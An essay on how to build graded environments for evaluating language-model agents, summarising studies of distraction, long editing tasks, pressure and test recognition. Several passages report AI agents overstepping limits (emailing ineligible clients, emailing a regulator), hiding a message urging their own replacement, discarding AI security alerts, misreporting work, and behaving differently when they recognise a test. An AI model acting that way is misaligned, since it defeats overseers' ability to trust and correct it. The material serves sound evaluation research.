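A language-model agent reads text, including instructions, documents and the output of tools such as a calendar or an email program, and writes either a reply or a command to a tool. To keep the policy frozen, the evaluator fixes the model's weights and sampling settings. Everything the model reads then counts as the environment, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any user's message). The conversation so far acts as the agent's memory, so every episode should start in a new conversation.

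Friction can be set halfway between that of tiles and that of concrete, but there is rarely a text halfway between "send the report" and "do not send the report". Evaluators therefore use one of two substitutes. They write a series of environments ordered by some property, such as the amount of irrelevant text or the forcefulness of an instruction, or they choose a set of features and switch each one on and off independently.

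### A five-step office task

Suppose an office uses an agent to book meeting rooms. In every episode it must book a room for 12 people, and it looks up the rooms' capacities in a shared folder. The folder is tidy in environment A and cluttered in environment B.

| Level | Path position | Documents in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | This year's room list |
| 1 | 0.25 | As before, plus the canteen menu |
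| 2 | 0.5 | As before, plus the parking rules |
| 3 | 0.75 | As before, plus last year's room list, with some different capacities |
| 4 | 1 | As before, plus a draft of next year's room list |

These levels are ordered because each folder contains everything in the one before it. As with other series of separate edits, the spacing between levels is unknown, since an outdated room list may change the task far more than a menu does. If success falls from 98% at level 2 to 70% at level 3, knowing which document was added at level 3 is therefore more useful than knowing how steep the drop looks. To check whether that document is enough to cause the drop by itself, the evaluator can add only last year's list to this year's.

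Ordering environments by the strength of their wording is less reliable. A model may not respond more strongly to "you must" than to "please try to", even though most readers would agree that "you must" is stronger. It helps to have several people rank the wordings before anyone runs the agent.

### Why the amount of text is a poor scale

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) describes a test that added irrelevant text in six amounts, doubling from 235 to 7,520 tokens (words or parts of words). On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-30B stayed within half a point of 99%. On a second task, a smaller model lost 3.5 points with the shortest addition and 8.5 with the longest. Neither pattern matched the decline in the models' performance when they had more options to choose from.

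The content of the added text can matter much more. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a task in which a model had to find a code among distracting items. There were always 50 distracting items, but the number that were easy to confuse with the right one varied. One such decoy cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two thirds. Items in the same format with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower accuracy. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the drops are large.

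Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured a fuller curve. They gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens. They then raised the share of "hard" passages, which were on topic but lacked the answer, from 0 to 100%. If each hard passage hurt performance equally, raising the share from 0 to 10% would cause 10% of the total drop. For one model and set of questions, it caused 58%. Most models and question sets also showed a disproportionately large early drop, though in some cases the first 10% caused none.

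The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text when it produces the next word. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, the weight on the passage with the answer is

1/(1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a is the combined pull of the other passages if all are easy to ignore, b is their pull if all are hard, and c is the pull of the remaining text. When a and b are large, the weight relative to its value at p = 0 is roughly 1/(1 + p(b/a − 1)). A ratio b/a of 33 reproduces the 76% drop in attention that they report for the first 10% of hard passages. With that ratio, the weight falls to 24% of its starting value at p = 0.1, 6% at p = 0.5 and 3% at p = 1. As with the robot that gets permanently stuck, the steep start does not require any change in how the agent works.

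How two levels rank in difficulty can depend on the agent. *MINTEval* (2026) reports tests that inserted one, three or five distracting sentences between the facts an agent needed. Some sentences came from novels and others imitated the facts' simple style. Agents generally performed worse when more sentences were inserted. The sentences from novels were especially harmful to an agent that searched its records for relevant passages, because the search often returned them. The two kinds had similar effects on an agent that read everything.

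### Longer tasks

The length of a task has a natural unit, such as the number of edits to a document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models office-style editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each job came with a second instruction that reversed it, for example splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original. The researchers chained ten of these pairs together and scored the document after each one:

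| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 would have appeared equal if the test had stopped after two edits. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the reason for measuring at several lengths still applies.

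Each edit took place in a new session, so the models had no memory of earlier edits. The decline therefore comes from damage that accumulates in the document, not from changes in the models' behaviour as the work goes on. The decline also slows over time. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content in each of the ten pairs of edits, it would have finished at about 56, not 71.5. This may be because the results average documents in easy fields, which stay nearly intact, with documents in hard fields, which lose most of their content early. For example, 17 of the 19 models made almost no errors in Python code.

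The software around the model is also part of the environment. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. An evaluator who changes the tools partway along a path may see a drop in scores that is unrelated to the length of the task.

### Levels of pressure

Evaluators often want to know whether an agent keeps to its instructions when someone presses it to break them. The wording of that pressure matters a great deal. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a test of how often pressure made three small models lose access to facts. Two people independently wrote six new versions each of the same kind of pressure. On average, the new versions' effect was 13 to 29 percentage points weaker than the original's, depending on the model. For one model, individual versions ranged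 from 22 points weaker to 8 points stronger. Each level of pressure therefore needs several wordings, because with only one, an evaluator could easily mistake a difference between sentences for a difference between levels.

Adding pressure can also introduce another change unnoticed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test of how strongly seven models preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Pressure raised the measure of impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold in a follow-up that repeated the same questions. The paper attributes most of the larger effect to the repetition, which a model may take as a request for a different answer. Repeating the questions in a neutral follow-up would be a useful control.

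*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) combined ordered levels with a switch. An agent at a fictional investment firm had to email a quarterly update to clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. Only 14 of the 415 people in the main version of the database qualified. A simulated manager sent up to six messages asking for more recipients, but never allowed the agent to drop a condition. The system prompt either stated the conditions or left them out.

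When the prompt stated the conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs after three messages. After six messages, it did so in 4 of 15 runs according to the results, though the abstract gives 2. With a vague prompt that left the conditions out, it did so in 13 of 15 runs after six messages. Leaving out the conditions clearly mattered, but 15 runs are too few to tell whether doubling the messages did. Voroshilov did not run the vague prompt without pressure, which would show whether the agent needed any pressure to email ineligible people.

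The study also measures searches and sent emails separately. In all 15 runs with six messages and stated conditions, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition, but it usually didn't email the extra people it found. A curve that counted only sent emails would not have shown these searches.

### Propensity Inference

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The experiment studied what makes models take "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions that break norms or go against what people intended. It used 11 environments built from six basic scenarios. In one, a model that filters spam can wrongly discard a security alert about an AI. In another, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company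 stop using the assistant.

They varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic, because theories of goal-seeking agents predict that these should matter:

| Factor | Values | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether people's goals conflict with the model's |
| Threat | 3 | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none |
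| Oversight | 2 | Whether a person will apparently review its actions |
| Efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would work |
| Reasoning privacy | 8 | Who can supposedly read its reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction against misalignment | 5 | From encouraging creativity to a detailed list of things to avoid |
| Independence instruction | 5 | From acting alone to deferring to people |
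| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How to think about the task |
| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant content there is |
| Date | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The label on the model's reasoning section |

These values allow about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers drew combinations at random, choosing each factor's value independently. They left out a few factors in scenarios where those factors did not fit. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and another language model judged whether each sample contained the unsanctioned action.

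They then fitted a logistic regression,

P(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))),

where b is a baseline for each model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i at its current value. Each value gets its own number. The five independence instructions therefore need no assumed spacing, and the fit itself estimates how far apart they are in effect.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by only 1.2. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to 2%, from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%. Effects multiply in this model, so if one factor doubles the odds and another triples them, a 5% rate becomes 24%.

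The goal instruction, goal conflict, the instruction against misalignment and the independence instruction had the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where a goal instruction or goal conflict had a clear effect on a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but they note that the clues about whether the action would work were subtler than those about conflict. More filler went with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's.

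They also used the Shapley value to divide the regression's explanatory power between the two groups of factors. Strategic factors received slightly over half, and their share was between 30% and 70% for most models. This share had no clear trend as models became more capable.

#### Choosing environments without biasing the result

The models typically did nothing unsanctioned in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to change the environments until some models did. This can make a factor seem to affect behaviour when it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator adjusts a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves in 5 of 50 runs, then removes the threat and finds that it misbehaves in 1 of 50. Some drop is likely even if the threat is irrelevant, because the evaluator chose details that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat present.

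Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To guard against it, they tested each adjustment on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and aimed to raise the average rate across combinations. They acknowledge that this protection is partial. They drew some values more often than others, such as goal conflict in 75% of samples, so the adjustments could still favour the common values. The precaution also makes comparisons between factors fairer, but it doesn't make the environments more typical of ordinary use.

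#### How far to trust the main effects

The effect of goal conflict depends heavily on a few environments. In one, a user tells the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it is scored as unsanctioned behaviour. Many models asked the user for clarification first, which this scoring doesn't distinguish from sabotage. When the researchers dropped this environment and three others that were similarly ambiguous, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank a lot for the more capable half of the models, while most other effects barely changed. Recording "asked for clarification" as a separate outcome would have avoided much of the problem.

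The regression also assumes that factors don't interact. The researchers tested only a few interactions, all involving efficacy, and found none that were significant. For a selection of models and environments, they repeated the same combinations 30 times to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. A larger regression that included details particular to each environment captured about half of what was predictable, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. The main effects are therefore good evidence of each factor's average influence, but they don't reliably predict what a model will do in a specific case.

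### One difficulty at a time in a grid game

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests models in a game where difficulty has a numerical scale. The model moves around a small grid described in text and sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. With every difficulty switched on, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on a 6-by-6 grid, 40% on an 8-by-8 grid and 26% on a 10-by-10 grid.

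Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then switched off all the difficulties and varied one at a time: errors in what the model sees, cells whose contents stay hidden until the model spends resources to inspect them, hazards that spread, and sudden moves to another part of the grid. Performance often rose and fell as a difficulty increased. Moderate errors appeared to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every 10 steps. They suggest that these frequent moves gave it free exploration.

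That may be right, but each point is an average of only five games. With three wins in five, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so chance could produce most of these bumps. Adding hidden cells may also have made the game easier rather than harder, which might explain why GPT-5 mini did best with the most of them. By the paper's description, the default map holds two key fragments, but the agent needs three. The third must come from a hidden cell or from one of two special tiles, each of which yields one at most half the time. Without hidden cells, even a perfect player would then find a third in at most 75% of games. A reference score from a program that knows the rules would show whether hidden cells made the game easier.

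Finally, the researchers pooled all the games and, for each model, fitted a logistic regression that predicted wins from nine features, such as grid width and distance to the door. A longer distance to the door generally went with losing. But the predictions were right only about 60% of the time. In the games with every difficulty on, always predicting a loss would have been right 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Like a psychometric function, the regression can't represent a rise followed by a fall, which the researchers reported in the single-feature tests.

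### How far apart are two text environments?

It would be convenient to space environments by how similar their texts are. A training experiment at Meta suggests that this would be misleading. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on one text environment at a time, then tested them on the other three. They ranked the trained copies on each unfamiliar environment and added up the ranks, so a low total is good:

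| Training environment | Average characters per state | Average steps per episode | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Models tended to do better in other environments when their training environment had more information in each state and required more planning. The researchers estimated the amount of information from the length of the text, and the amount of planning from the length of episodes. Realism and similarity of text did not explain the results. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but the model trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 10% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 13% for the model trained on the abstract puzzle and 18% for the starting model.

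Training on ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on SciWorld lowered success in ALFWorld only from 21.9% to 19.8%. Any ordinary measure of distance between the two environments is the same in both directions, so it could not predict both results by itself.

With only four environments, many properties could correlate with the ranking by chance, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They therefore tested the effect of the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. Compared with training the same starting model, the one in the table, without the extra text, this raised total success in unfamiliar environments by 7% for ALFWorld, 33% for WebShop and 6% for Sokoban. The result supports a causal role for the amount of information during training, but the experiment did not test how a frozen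 agent reacts to longer text. For a test path, it seems better to report several measurable properties of each environment, such as text length, the number of confusable documents and the steps required, than to combine them into one similarity score.

### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator may want a path from an artificial test (A) to real use (B). Here a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Let q(α) be the probability that it does so at path position α. If it misbehaves at a rate r_T when it recognises a test and r_D when it does not, the observed rate is

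q(α)r_T + (1 − q(α))r_D.

Suppose the room-booking agent falsely reports a booking as complete in 1% of episodes that it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If the share of episodes it recognises as tests falls from 95% to 5% along the path, the rate of false reports rises from 1.45% to 9.55%. The evaluator might blame the cluttered folder or the impatient user introduced along the path, although neither had any effect.

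The feature under study can itself lead the agent to suspect a test. In *Propensity Inference*, Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least some suspicion of a test in 30% of the samples checked. Goal conflict raised the odds of such remarks in the Claude 4.5 models, at most about twofold. Part of a factor's apparent effect on behaviour could therefore come from the agent recognising the test.

Evaluators measure test recognition by searching the model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, or by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It treats the ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound.

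Ordinary tests differ greatly from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

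### Building tests from real conversations

Williams and colleagues made tests harder for models to recognise by taking de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having a new model write the next reply. On three measures of recognition, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for an existing set of difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

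The method's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers used what amounts to a three-point path. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor, then on conversations from its own release, and compared both with GPT-5.4 in real use. The first step changes only the conversations, and the second changes only the technical setting. Most of the largest errors came from the change in setting. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

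Tools are the hardest part to copy, because a test can't let an unreleased model edit live files. In one study, another language model simulated the tools' responses. When GPT-5.4 was given a real transcript and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

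In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models recognise a test by its task or by its surroundings. They compared real coding sessions with simulated sessions on the same tasks, and then with simulated sessions that tested for sabotage of safety research. Models could barely tell the real sessions from the simulated ones on the same tasks, and the best model was right 62% of the time. They identified the sabotage tests more reliably. The simulated surroundings were therefore fairly convincing, and the models probably recognised the sabotage tests mostly by their tasks. The researchers argue that recognising a test by its task does less damage if the same tasks also occur in real use, because a model would suspect a test there too.

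### Realism can change the feature as well

Ahlqvist and colleagues built an ordered scale of realism. In their tests, one model plays the user and the tools while another is examined. At higher levels, the first model drafts more versions of each message and revises them more often, using advice from a copy of the examined model on what would look real. They then asked the examined model to compare each test transcript with a real one. All four models judged the test more real more often at the top level than in the ordinary version: 26% of comparisons against 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% against 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 7% against 2% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6% against 1% for GPT-5.5. All of these rates are well below the 50% that guessing would give.

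Troubling behaviour became more common in three of the models and less common in GPT-5.5. We can't conclude that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it is less sure of being tested, because the scenarios also became longer, more gradual and less blunt. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, received a curt order to stand down and could reach nobody else. The more realistic tests never contained those three conditions together.

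To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run the same scenario with and without the feature at each level of realism. Suppose that adding a deadline raises the room-booking agent's false reports from 4% to 12% in an artificial test, but only from 6% to 7% in a version built from real office conversations. The odds ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.2, and the evaluator should expect the effect of deadlines in the office to be closer to 1.2.
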